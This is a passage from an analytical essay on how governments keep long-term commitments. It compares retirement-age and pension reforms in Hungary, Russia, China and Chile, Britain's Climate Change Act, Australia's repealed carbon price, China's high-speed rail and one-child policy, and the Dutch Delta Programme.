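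The explanation is plausible, but the two cases fit it less well than the conclusion suggests. Russia was not yet an autocracy when Hungary raised its retirement age. The rating organisation Freedom House classed it as "partly free" until 2004, and the obstacle in the 1990s was conflict between the president and a hostile parliament, which is common in democracies. Hungary's quick reversal is also doubtful evidence for democracy, because Fidesz began weakening the courts and the free press in the same year. *An illiberal welfare state emerging?*, a study of Hungary and Turkey, found that democratic decline itself makes rapid changes to the welfare state easier, so Orbán may have been able to move fast because he faced few checks on his power.

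Hungary and Russia also differed in their finances. Hungary's budget deficit reached 9.26% of GDP in 2006, while Russia ran surpluses from 2002 to 2008 and built up reserves from oil and gas. Hungary also had more old people for each person of working age, so Russia could afford to wait longer. The best evidence for the fear of unrest is that between 2005 and 2018 Putin put off raising the retirement age, even though he was firmly in control and economists were urging him to act.

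### China's long delay and three-day decision

China took even longer to change its retirement ages, despite its reputation for planning public works far ahead. It had set them in the 1950s at 60 for men, 55 for women in white-collar jobs and 50 for women in manual ones. Life expectancy has risen from 48.8 years in 1958 to 78, and in 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences projected that the main pension fund would run out of money by 2035.

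China's labour ministry studied a change to the retirement age as early as 2005, and the authorities had been considering one since 2008, according to Cai and Zuo's *China's pension reform a 'milestone', but will it fix funding woes?* In 2013 the Communist Party put a gradual increase on its reform agenda. In March 2015 the minister responsible said the government would draw up a plan that year, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Raise Retirement Age to Bolster Workforce, Ease Pension Pressure* (2024), but no plan appeared. The proposal came up again in the five-year plan for 2021–2025 and at a party meeting in July 2024.

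For more than a decade, Chinese state media polls had found overwhelming opposition to raising the retirement age. People worried about youth unemployment, about employers who would not hire older workers, and about losing grandparents who looked after children. Yi Fuxian, a demographer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Cai and Zuo that Beijing had delayed because it feared a political backlash. Chinese leaders waited at least 16 years even though they did not need to win an election.

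On 10 September 2024 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws, announced that it was considering raising the retirement age. It approved the change three days later. Bills normally go through three readings, with drafts published for comment, and officials had repeatedly promised to consult the public on this one. Hu's *Delaying Retirement via Procedural Shortcut* explains that the committee instead used a type of decision meant mainly for short, narrow or urgent measures, which it can pass after a single reading without consultation. Drafts of labour contract legislation in 2007 and 2012 had together drawn almost 750,000 comments. A similar response would have delayed the retirement decision for months or years, and most comments would probably have been hostile.

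Censors suppressed criticism after the decision was announced. The state news agency's post announcing it received more than 5,200 replies, but only about two dozen were visible four days later, and none were critical. Censors also removed copies of a 2013 newspaper commentary that people had begun to share, which warned that raising the retirement age without proper consultation would break a contract with a whole generation.

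China is raising its retirement ages over 15 years from January 2025, to 63 for men, 58 for women in managerial or specialist jobs and 55 for other women. According to *China's Reform on Gradual Delay of the Retirement Age* (Ke, 2025), the age rises by one month for every four months' difference in date of birth for men and for women in the higher category, and by one month for every two months' difference for other women. For men, this comes to three months per birth year, the same pace as the French reform. The three-year increase is therefore spread over 12 birth years, and the last group works three years longer, so the phase-in takes 15 years.

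The reform is also less strict than the new retirement ages suggest. Workers may retire up to three years early, though never below the old age for their group, so a man with enough years of contributions will still be able to retire at 60 after the phase-in is complete. The required years of contributions will rise from 15 to 20, starting in 2030. China's leaders made the policy quite cautious even though they could silence their critics.

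### Fast decisions and lasting ones

Hungary's government took less time than Russia's to end the private accounts, but the accounts lasted about 12 years in both countries. The type of regime seems to have affected how the accounts ended more than how long they lasted.

Hungary's two reforms are useful to compare because they took place under the same constitution and the same rival parties. The higher retirement age survived changes of government, and Prisiazhniuk and Sokhey found no serious debate about halting it, but the private accounts did not survive. One obvious difference is that the higher age saved the government money every year, while the accounts cost it money. The accounts also lacked a constituency that gained from them and would defend them. They were too small for the public to care much about, and private funds had no time to organise a campaign before the accounts were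 gone. If regime type were decisive, the two reforms should have fared more alike.

It is too early to say much about whether the reforms in Russia and China will last. Russia's higher retirement age had been law for three years when the comparison's data ended in 2021, and the president who introduced it was still in office. China's has been in force for less than two years. Olson's argument implies that the main test of a reform is whether it survives a ruler's fall or a successor's arrival, and neither country has changed rulers since its reform. China's procedure adds another risk, because a committee that can raise the retirement age in three days can presumably lower it, or raise it again, just as fast. Hu argues that the shortcut damaged trust in the legislature and will make the next unpopular reform harder.

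### Evidence from more countries

Some autocrats, however, do act fast and on a large scale, at least when they do not fear the people who lose. *Privatization of Social Security* describes how Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship in Chile decreed the privatisation of pensions in late 1980, to take effect the following year. No country had privatised its pensions before. *When Do Pension Reforms Happen?* (Abrokwa, Boadi-Mensah and Laar, 2026) cites earlier research showing that Chile and one-party Mexico went further with privatisation than democratic Uruguay and Costa Rica, where organised groups protected the public system.

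Democracy seems to make little difference to when countries privatise their pensions. Leibrecht and Fong (2017), in *Economic Crises and Globalisation as Drivers of Pension Privatisation*, followed 96 countries, of which 28 privatised part or all of their pensions between 1981 and 2012. More democratic countries privatised slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extreme inflation, averaging over 100% a year, shortened the expected wait before privatisation by about 31%. An earlier study by the political scientist Sarah Brooks had found that democracy did matter, but most such factors were no longer significant in her later work.

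Spruk and Verbič, in *Political Economy of Pension Reform*, found that pension reform in 34 countries between 1970 and 2013 was more likely where the head of government faced stronger constraints and more political competition. This is closer to the Hungarian pattern and supports Jacobs's argument that divided power can help a country accept long-term costs. But their sample consists mainly of rich countries, so the finding is better evidence about differences among democracies than about dictatorships.

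Fear of unrest, at least, has a basis in fact. *Retirement challenges amidst demographic changes* (Stowell, Zeng and Kugler, 2026) studied 41 ageing countries from 1980 to 2020 and found that an index of political turmoil, including strikes, riots and demonstrations, was about a third higher when people retired a year later on average. The study used the age at which people actually stopped working, not the legal retirement age, and left differences between regimes to future research.

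Major reforms are also too rare for statistics to settle the question soon. Abrokwa and colleagues counted only 112 in 183 countries from 2000 to 2024, about one per country every 40 years, and did not test for the effect of regime type. The larger studies are weakest on durability because they mostly record when a reform passes, not whether it lasts. Leibrecht and Fong's list of countries that privatised their pensions includes Argentina, Bolivia and Hungary, even though all three had already closed their private accounts.

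## Britain's Climate Change Act

Raising the retirement age starts to save a government money within a few years, and the savings stay in the country. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is harder for politicians to support, because their own country bears the costs now, while most of the avoided damage is decades away and in other countries. Britain still made a legal commitment to cut emissions in its Climate Change Act of 2008, which has outlasted seven prime ministers and reached its 18th anniversary in November 2026. A law with a constant 5% risk of repeal each year would have about a 40% chance of lasting that long.

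### A target for 2050 and a cap for every five years

The Act makes a government minister responsible for ensuring that Britain's net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level, which means removing at least as much greenhouse gas as the country still emits. Parliament originally set the target at 80%, and Theresa May's Conservative government raised it to 100%, usually called net zero, in 2019.

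With only a target for 2050, each government could leave the work to the next one. So the government must also set carbon budgets under the Act, each capping total emissions over five years, 12 years in advance. The seventh covers 2038 to 2042. As energy secretary, Miliband (2026) set it at the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 107 million a year, about 87% less than in 1990. Britain will hold at least two general elections before that budget begins. A later government can alter a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and it must first ask for independent advice.

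That advice comes from the Climate Change Committee, a body of experts that the Act created. The committee recommends a level for each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government has to respond to the reports but doesn't have to accept them. Unlike a central bank, the committee has no decision-making power. The Act also doesn't prescribe any policies, as Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) points out. It only requires ministers to have a plan capable of meeting the budgets.

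Parliament votes on each carbon budget before it sees the plan for meeting it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, objected to this in 2023 and wanted Parliament to consider both together. For the seventh budget, the Labour government promised to publish an assessment of costs and benefits before the vote and the full plan afterwards. Voting first makes an ambitious budget easier to pass but postpones the argument about who will pay for it.

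### What a court can enforce

Campaigners have twice won High Court challenges to the government's plan for the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. In July 2022 the court ruled the plan unlawful because it gave too little detail on how the target would be met. Ministers published a new version in March 2023, which the court rejected in May 2024, partly because the minister who approved it had wrongly assumed that every policy in it would deliver in full. The deadline for a third version was extended to October 2025 because of the 2024 election. Britain therefore went more than three years without a lawful plan for meeting a legally binding target.

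The judges could make ministers redo their plans and publish the results. They could not choose the policies, and they did not order specific measures such as insulating houses or closing power stations. No one knows what a court would do if Britain exceeded a carbon budget, because the country met the first three, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and the Act sets no fine. By the time a budget is missed, the ministers most responsible will probably have left office. The planning duty is more useful because it applies to current ministers, though they face only embarrassment and extra work if they breach it.

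### A bidding war between parties

The Act began as a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Two of its staff drafted a bill in 2005. Tony Blair's Labour government thought a new law unnecessary. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December and wanted to improve his party's image, adopted the idea and published his own bill. According to a former aide, the environment secretary, David Miliband, said that Labour could not be the only major party against it. The government dropped its opposition in November 2006.

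Cameron asked for a stronger bill than he got, with annual targets and an independent commission that could adjust them, but Labour insisted that ministers keep that power. In October 2008, 465 MPs, including 131 Conservatives, voted for the bill, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

Jacobs's work on pensions suggests that governments accept long-term costs when they feel safe from electoral defeat, but in Britain competition for votes produced the Climate Change Act. The Act was an unusual investment because it didn't immediately raise anyone's taxes or bills. Its costs would come from later measures, most of which nobody had designed yet.

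### Where the committee has influence

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) collected every mention of the committee in Parliament between 2008 and 2018. All the major parties used the committee's analysis, and its influence grew over the decade. MPs cited it on energy policy and spending on flood defences as well as carbon budgets. The committee mostly supplied information that both sides trusted, and the study found little sign that politicians twisted its work or used it to justify decisions they had already made.

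Mentions in Parliament are better evidence of the committee's influence over debates than over decisions. A dispute in 2011 is stronger evidence of an effect on a decision. The Treasury and the business department resisted the committee's proposed carbon budget for 2023 to 2027, and the cabinet accepted it only on condition of a review in 2014. The rule on changing budgets put the burden of proof on those who wanted to weaken them. At the review, the committee advised that circumstances had not changed enough to justify a looser budget, and the government kept it unchanged.

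Governments have set every carbon budget at the level the committee advised, including the seventh (Climate Change Laws of the World, *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026). Ministers have followed its advice on particular policies much less often, ignoring its recommendations on airport expansion and diets, for example. The theory of time inconsistency would predict this, because today's ministers can set a target for 2040 at almost no political risk, whereas restricting airports makes enemies immediately.

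A government can also weaken the committee without changing the law. The same three researchers warned that lost funding and slow recruitment of experts could undermine it, according to Research Professional News' *Climate change advice under threat, report finds* (2018). After its chairman left in 2023, the committee had no permanent chairman for about two years.

### Emissions fell, but the Act may not be the reason

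By 2024, British emissions were about 54% below their 1990 level, excluding international flights and shipping. They had fallen by only about a fifth when the Act passed in 2008. The average decline rose from a little over 1% a year before the Act to around 3.5% a year afterwards, which looks like strong evidence that the Act worked.

But much of the later fall came from the end of coal power. Coal supplied around 40% of British electricity in 2012 and has supplied none since the last plant closed in September 2024. A charge on power stations' carbon emissions, European pollution rules and subsidies for wind and solar power contributed, and each had its own legal basis. The Act may have prompted some of these measures, since ministers needed policies to meet the budgets, but others would probably have happened anyway. The financial crisis also cut emissions just as the first budget began.

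Britain was already reducing emissions through policy before 2008. In *Unilateral climate policies can substantially reduce national carbon pollution* (2021), Lépissier and Mildenberger used data from other countries to estimate what Britain would have emitted without a package of climate measures from 2001. They found that emissions per person in 2005 were 9.8% lower than they would have been without the package. Anyone who simply compares the years before and after 2008 will therefore credit the Act with some of the effect of earlier policies.

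Critics also object that the official count leaves out emissions from making the goods Britain imports. Claire Coutinho, the Conservatives' energy spokesperson, argued in the party's *Energy is prosperity* (2025) that closing all of British industry and importing its products would count as a success under the targets. She is right about the accounting, but most of the industrial decline came before the Act. Smeeton, in *Analysis*, notes that employment in industrial production fell from 8.6 million in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002. The Act did not cause that decline or the fall in emissions that came with it.

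The Act's effect on policy is easier to judge than its effect on emissions, and it has been uneven. In 2015 the government cancelled a £1 billion competition to build plants that capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, though Labour later reversed the delay. The legal targets became stricter over the same period. The Act protected the targets from repeal but did not stop governments from weakening the policies needed to meet them.

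### The pledge to repeal it

On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party wins the next election, which is due by August 2029. The party would replace it with an energy strategy that puts low prices first. Repeal would also remove the committee's legal basis, since the committee exists only because of the Act. Coutinho complained that Britain had given too much control to "people who pay no price for being wrong", naming the committee and the courts. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of her government's "unwavering commitment" to the same targets. Theresa May called the repeal plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*).

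In late 2026 the Act is still in force, but it no longer has cross-party support. The Commons approved the seventh carbon budget on 24 June 2026 by 329 votes to 93. Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists voted in favour. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, as did all six voting members of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Opponents made up 22% of those voting, compared with about 1% in the 2008 vote on the Act. A day earlier, the House of Lords had passed a non-binding motion regretting the budget by 61 votes to 60, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

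Neither opposition party has softened its position since. In August the Conservative Party's *The Hidden Cost of Net Zero* (2026) called for the abolition of "counterproductive Net Zero legislation". Reform UK would scrap the net zero target and cancel existing contracts for renewable energy. It has only a handful of MPs, but until shortly before September 2026 it had led national polls for more than a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026). Badenoch has ruled out a pact with Reform, The Irish Times' *Back from the brink?* (2026) reported in October, but the two parties could vote for the same repeal bill without one.

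Labour still supports the target but has become less willing to pay for it. Conflict in the Middle East has disrupted oil and gas supplies, and fossil fuel prices rose by 83% in the year to September 2026. In his October budget, the chancellor, John Healey, called the government "unshakably committed" to net zero but made cheaper energy its first priority. To help pay for defence, he took £1 billion from a home insulation programme and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture projects. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) found that the insulation programme may lose up to another £4.7 billion. The following month, Paul's *Cop out?* (2026) reported that living costs had displaced the environment as a concern for voters and many politicians.

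Public support for the remaining emissions cuts may also be harder to win. By the Conservatives' figures, only about 10% of emissions now come from the electricity grid, with the rest coming from transport, heating and elsewhere. Replacing boilers and cars requires much more of most households than replacing a coal plant with wind turbines, which affects them mainly through their bills.

A government that wanted to repeal the Act would need Parliament to pass a new law. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently, so a party with a solid majority in the Commons could repeal it. Estelle Dehon, a barrister who specialises in climate change, told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar new commitments would breach Britain's climate treaties and international human rights law. The trade agreement with the European Union also contains rules against weakening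 climate protection. These obligations would make repeal slower and more expensive but would not stop a determined government.

The Act's survival for 18 years is weaker evidence of durability than it seems. The American studies of agencies and programmes found that they are in danger when people who opposed them gain power. Britain's governing party changed in 2010 and 2024, but both new governments supported the Act, so its opponents have not yet been in a position to repeal it.

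### Australia's two-year carbon price

Australia shows what can happen when an opponent does take office. Before the 2010 election, Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, promised that there would be no carbon tax. She then led a minority government that depended on the Greens and independents, and in October 2011 the lower house passed a carbon price by 74 votes to 72. From July 2012, several hundred large polluters paid A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, promised to abolish the charge and made it a central issue of the 2013 election, which he won.

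The Senate, where Labor and the Greens still had a majority, rejected the repeal at first. After new senators took their seats in July 2014, it approved the repeal by 39 votes to 32. The Senate had delayed Abbott by about ten months.

Gillard's government had tried to build support for the carbon price by using much of the revenue to fund tax cuts and higher benefits. But the law didn't tie the tax cuts and benefits to the carbon price, so Abbott could abolish the price and let households keep the money. They might have protected the price better if voters had known that they would lose the money if it was abolished.

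Abbott also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, an advisory body much like Britain's committee, and a public bank that lends to clean energy projects. The Senate refused, and both survived. In 2022 a new Labor government wrote emissions targets for 2030 and 2050 into law, but it did not bring back the economy-wide carbon price. In Australia, as in Britain, targets and advisers were easier to keep than measures that people paid for directly.

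Britain and Australia differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Britain's law had cross-party support and few immediate costs, while Australia's had narrow support and a visible price from the first day. Either difference could explain why one law lasted and the other didn't. The two differences seem connected, because cross-party support in Britain has recently faded as the costs became more visible.

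### Why some democracies accept the cost

Finnegan's 2022 study offers a more general explanation, which credits proportional voting and regular bargaining between industry and the state. A government that wants to cut emissions has to decide how much society should pay now for a later benefit, and who should pay. It can put the cost on consumers, who may vote it out, or on producers, who may lobby against it or threaten to move abroad. Proportional voting helps with consumers, and regular bargaining helps with producers.

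Proportional electoral rules make it less dangerous for a governing party to raise consumers' costs. When seats follow votes closely, a party that loses two points of support over a fuel tax loses about 2% of the seats, and it may well return to office in a coalition. Under Britain's rules, the same loss of support can flip dozens of close contests. Labour won 63% of the seats in 2024 with about 34% of the vote. Regular bargaining makes producers easier to win over, because firms have more reason to believe an offer of compensation when they expect to negotiate again next year.

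*The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews 57 studies of long-term policy, several of which agree with Finnegan. Finnegan's later work links weaker electoral competition to higher petrol taxes, and case studies from Europe, Australia, California and Tokyo link electoral safety to stricter climate policy. Power-sharing also reassures a government that its successor will not simply reverse its policies, since parties now in office will probably have a say later.

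However, research on the US House of Representatives found that members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental bills shortly before an election. Members who took large sums from the oil and gas industry voted against such bills at other times, but moved toward the public's view as the election approached. An election can therefore push politicians toward a long-term policy if voters already want it.

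A more basic problem is that proportional voting and regular bargaining tend to occur together, mostly in a small group of northern European countries. Those countries also share high levels of trust and large welfare states. Their institutions seldom change, so studies can rarely compare a country before and after a change. This makes it hard to tell whether the institutions cause stricter policy or something else about these countries causes both.

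Britain has neither of the institutions in Finnegan's theory, yet it passed one of the world's first comprehensive climate laws. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about imposing costs, because the Act itself imposed hardly any. The Act may be better understood as a substitute for the missing institutions. Denmark pursues the same goal through agreements between political parties, much as Sweden does with pensions. According to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, these agreements are one reason Denmark's climate council was thought to have had little influence.

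### Democracies and autocracies

Whether democracies do better than autocracies on climate depends on the measure, and political commitments are the measure that favours them most. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Bättig and Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments to limiting climate change. That difference may matter less now that countries responsible for about three-quarters of global emissions, including China, have announced net zero goals, though many have not put them into law.

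Ogami describes a study by Fankhauser and colleagues, which found that democracies pass more climate laws on average, but significantly fewer in election years. Another study, covering 125 countries, found that ruling parties produced fewer environmental laws and regulations in the year before a legislative election. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing governments all passed climate laws roughly in proportion to their time in office.

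These laws do seem to have some effect. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Each new climate law reduced annual carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% during its first three years and by 1.79% after that, compared with what they would have been without it. If the effects of separate laws compound, ten laws would eventually lower emissions per unit of GDP by about 17%. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law. However, counting laws gives a minor labelling rule the same weight as the Climate Change Act, and emissions may have been about to fall anyway in countries that passed many laws.

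The advantage of democracies mostly disappears when measured by actual emissions. Bättig and Bernauer found no clear effect of democracy on the level or trend of emissions. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina 2018) used data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries emitted less only where corruption was low. A corrupt democracy may pass the same law as a less corrupt one but fail to enforce it.

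These results depend on how researchers account for wealth. Democracies are richer on average, and rich countries use more energy but can also afford cleaner technology. A study that doesn't adjust for income mixes the effects of democracy with those of prosperity. But if democracy helps countries grow, adjusting for income removes part of democracy's effect. Most studies also count emissions where goods are made, which makes rich democracies that import those goods look cleaner.

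Researchers can control for many differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time. The estimated effect of regime type then depends on countries that changed regime, and a stable democracy like Britain or a stable autocracy like China contributes almost nothing to it. Many of the countries that changed were in eastern Europe around 1990, where emissions fell sharply because communist heavy industry collapsed at about the time people began to vote. Researchers can easily mistake a reduction caused by factory closures for an effect of elections.

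## Infrastructure in China and the Netherlands

China and the Netherlands both build on a large scale for needs that are decades away. China opened its first fully high-speed railway line in 2008 and had 50,400 km of high-speed line by the end of 2025. The Netherlands is strengthening its flood defences to a standard that should protect every resident by 2050. In China, the central government sets the goals, and local officials who meet them can expect promotion. The Dutch programme depends on a law, a commissioner and a separate fund.

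### How a plan becomes a railway

In 2004 China's cabinet, the State Council, approved a plan for 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020. Five-year plans then listed the projects for each period. The World Bank report *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019) explains that nobody can alter such a plan once it has been released. The State Council did revise its own targets in 2008 and 2016, but raised them both times. By the end of 2020 the network was more than three times as long as the original plan required.

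For a typical Chinese line, the national railway company and a provincial government form a joint company. Together they contribute about half the cost, with the province often giving land instead of cash, and the joint company borrows the rest. The state owns most Chinese banks, and they can assume that the government will back a state railway's debt. High-speed lines cost an average of $17–21 million per km, about two-thirds of the cost in other countries.

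Local officials have their own reasons to build. The Communist Party appoints and promotes provincial and city leaders, and for decades it favoured those whose economies grew fast. Construction raises growth immediately, while the loans fall due long after most officials have moved to another post. Many cities also made money by putting their new station on undeveloped land and selling the plots around it to developers. At least 139 cities have a "new town" around a station like this. Some of these new towns are lively, but many have failed.

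China's railway is weaker evidence of patience than it seems, because building on credit brings jobs and land sales at once and leaves the debt for later. China's leaders long put off raising the retirement age, where the public anger comes before the savings. A crisis like the global financial crisis of 2008 makes most long-term commitments harder to keep, but it made the railway more attractive, and the government expanded the plan to stimulate the economy.

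The programme faced a serious test in 2011. In February the government dismissed the railways minister, Liu Zhijun, for corruption, and in July two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The government lowered train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new lines. China changed its top leader in 2012 and broke up the railway ministry in 2013. Construction continued, probably because so many provinces, builders and manufacturers now depended on it.

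### Busy trains, large debts

The network is well used. China Daily's *China's railway network sets new records in 2025* (2026) reported that passengers made 4.255 billion trips on China's railways in 2025, though this figure includes ordinary trains. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the high-speed network of 2015 earned an economic return of 8% a year, counting benefits such as the time passengers saved as well as the railway's own savings.

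That return depends heavily on traffic. The average stretch of line carried 23 million passengers a year. At 15 million the return would fall to about 5%, and at 7 million to zero. Newer lines probably have lower returns, because they often serve smaller cities, while the 2015 network linked many of the largest. The World Bank helped finance about 2,600 km of these lines, so it had a stake in the result.

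The plan's emphasis has also shifted from relieving overcrowded main lines, its aim in 2004, to connecting poorer regions and supporting the growth of cities. Such a change can be reasonable, but it also means that building can continue after the original problem is solved. The current target is about 60,000 km by 2030.

China's national railway company owed about 6.2 trillion yuan (roughly $900 billion) in mid-2025. In 2024 it borrowed 782 billion yuan and repaid 768 billion, so it was largely replacing old debt with new. It made 3.9 billion yuan in profit that year after paying 164 billion in financing costs. Its finances have since improved slightly. In the first nine months of 2026 it made 13 billion yuan on revenue of 914.3 billion, and its debts fell to 61.49% of its assets, according to Xinhua's *前三季度国铁集团实现营业总收入9143亿元* (2026). Lower interest rates have also helped. The company paid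 5.1% on ten-year bonds in January 2018 and 2.09% in January 2026.

### Does central control produce better projects?

*Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea that China builds better than democracies. It used data on 95 Chinese road and rail projects, built between 1984 and 2008 and worth $52 billion in 2010 prices. None was a high-speed railway. Adjusted for inflation, costs went over budget on three-quarters of the projects, and the average overrun was 30.6%. The overruns did not differ significantly from those on 806 projects in rich democracies.

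Chinese projects took 4.3 years on average and finished 5.9% behind schedule, compared with 6.9 years and 42.7% in the democracies. Ansar and colleagues suspect that Chinese officials and contractors had incentives to finish quickly even if safety, quality or public consultation suffered.

Ansar and colleagues judged that 55% of the 65 Chinese projects with both cost and traffic data were worth less than they cost. Planners typically expected benefits of 1.4 to 1.5 times the cost. An average cost overrun would reduce a ratio of 1.45 to about 1.1, so the project would still be worthwhile. But on about 65% of the routes, traffic also fell short of the forecast, by an average of 41%, and both problems together would reduce the ratio to about 0.65. Ansar and colleagues predicted that China was heading for a financial crisis caused by infrastructure unless it built less and chose better projects.

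In *About that China infrastructure paper that is making the rounds*, the China analyst Batson (2016) agreed that China was probably building too much but thought the study did little to prove it. All the projects had loans from the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, so the results might reflect those banks' procedures. If China manages projects about as well as other countries, a crisis would have to come from the amount it builds, and the study gave no figures for total infrastructure spending. Batson saw a simpler problem in that state infrastructure companies earned about 2% on their assets and paid about 5% on their debts.

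Later research on roads financed by the Asian Development Bank found that returns fell only slightly short of forecasts. The predicted crisis has not happened in ten years, although China has had a long property slump and many of its local governments are deep in debt. Falling interest rates have also narrowed the gap that worried Batson. The findings on speed and cost overruns look more secure than the prediction, and together they suggest that central control helps a government complete projects more than it helps it choose them.

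### A birth limit that outlived its purpose

China's one-child policy shows the danger of a commitment that is too durable. In 1980 the Communist Party called on couples to have only one child to slow population growth. Women had averaged nearly six births in 1970 but fewer than three by the end of the 1970s, so most of the fall came before the policy. The party suggested in its announcement that a different policy might be possible in 30 years.

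Local officials received birth targets, and those who missed them could be denied promotion whatever else they had achieved. They enforced the limit with fines and, in many cases, forced abortions and sterilisations. Many rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and ethnic minorities had looser limits. By the early 1990s fertility had fallen below about 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population stable in the long run. Yet the government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016. It raised the limit to three in 2021, and the population began to shrink the following year.

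Demographers had been petitioning for a change since 2004. But a large family-planning bureaucracy depended on the policy for its jobs, and local governments collected the fines. The targets also made the birth data that leaders needed to reconsider the policy less reliable, because officials and parents both had reasons to hide births. When surveys showed very low fertility, the family-planning authorities could argue that the true figure was higher. Couples who wanted more children could not make their case through elections or a free press.

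The railway and the birth limit relied on similar career incentives. In both cases, the central government gave officials a numerical target, and they pursued it whether or not it still served its original purpose.

### What changes when a ruler dies

Olson argued that an autocrat's promises are least safe when the autocrat leaves power. This is hard to test by comparing one leader with the next, because elections and coups often happen when the economy is already in trouble. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

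For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after, then tested whether the changes were bigger than the usual ups and downs in those countries. If leaders made no difference, the ratio of actual to usual variation would be about 1. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. They estimate that replacing an average autocrat with one who is one standard deviation better (a measure of the typical spread between leaders) adds 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. They detected no effect in democracies. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats, but not after those of democratic leaders.

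The death of an autocrat did not raise or lower growth on average, but it made the future less predictable, which is a problem for any commitment that the next ruler has to keep. Jones and Olken found a strong effect in autocracies without political parties and none in those with parties. This may help to explain why China's railway plan survived the change of leader in 2012. But a ruling party does not guarantee continuity. Mao Zedong led a one-party state, and China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under him to 5.9% afterwards.

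The result for democracies rests on only 22 democratic leaders, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) later tried to measure each leader's contribution to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. It is therefore easier to show that autocrats affect growth in general than to identify which ones did. Growth is also only an indirect measure of whether a government keeps its promises.

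### A fixed standard and changeable measures

In 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The country spent the next four decades building dams and storm barriers. The successor to that work, the Delta Programme, is meant to prepare for future floods. A law in force since 2012 requires the government to publish the programme every year with the national budget.

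A delta commissioner drafts the programme and recommends what to do next. Like Britain's Climate Change Committee, the commissioner cannot order ministers to act, but the cabinet publishes a response. The money comes from the Delta Fund, a separate part of the national budget that can carry unspent money into the next year. Regional water boards, which have their own elections and taxes, help pay for the dikes and carry out much of the work.

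Since 2017, Dutch law has set the required strength of each stretch of dike according to how much harm a flood there would cause. Under the basic standard, nobody living behind the dikes should face a yearly risk of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people still in an area, and half the residents could leave in time. The yearly chance of a flood there must then be no more than 1 in 500, because 1/500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1/100,000. Areas where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage have stricter standards. The Delta Programme (2024) report keeps 2050 as the target date for giving everyone the basic protection.

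The law does not fix the measures in the same way. Planners estimate how much the sea can rise before a given dike or barrier is no longer good enough, and how long a replacement would take. Suppose a barrier will work until the sea has risen another 50 cm, and replacing it takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, work has to start in 80 years, but at 15 mm a year it has to start in about 13. A new forecast therefore changes when the work starts, but not the standard.

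The programme reviews its strategy every six years using new climate scenarios and research on sea-level rise. The latest review appeared in September 2026. The commissioner, Co Verdaas, said carrying on as before was not an option, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). The review calls for new pumps at IJmuiden, which may cost about €2 billion, and for preparations to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam. It also warns that farmers in some areas may have to change their crops and households should expect flooded cellars more often.

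China's family-planning officials had no comparable duty to regularly review whether their policy still made sense. But flexible measures also make it easier for a government to postpone an expensive dike by saying that it is waiting for better forecasts, and a 2050 deadline leaves plenty of time for such delays.

### Less money than the standard needs

The fund has lasted but has not kept up with costs. In 2016 the government extended it by two years, to 2030, and its planning now runs to 2050. The Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* page puts the money available through 2050 at €27.4 billion and the need at €30.8 billion, a shortfall of 11%. The page also reports the commissioner's warning that continued pressure on budgets and contractor supply could force "potentially drastic decisions".

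The gap for the dikes alone may be much wider. In 2023 the infrastructure ministry found that about 2,000 km of flood defences needed work by 2050, or about 74 km a year. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reported that the government had set aside €12.6 billion for work that could cost €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion. The 2026 review found that the country spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and adapting to the climate, and needs to spend at least twice that.

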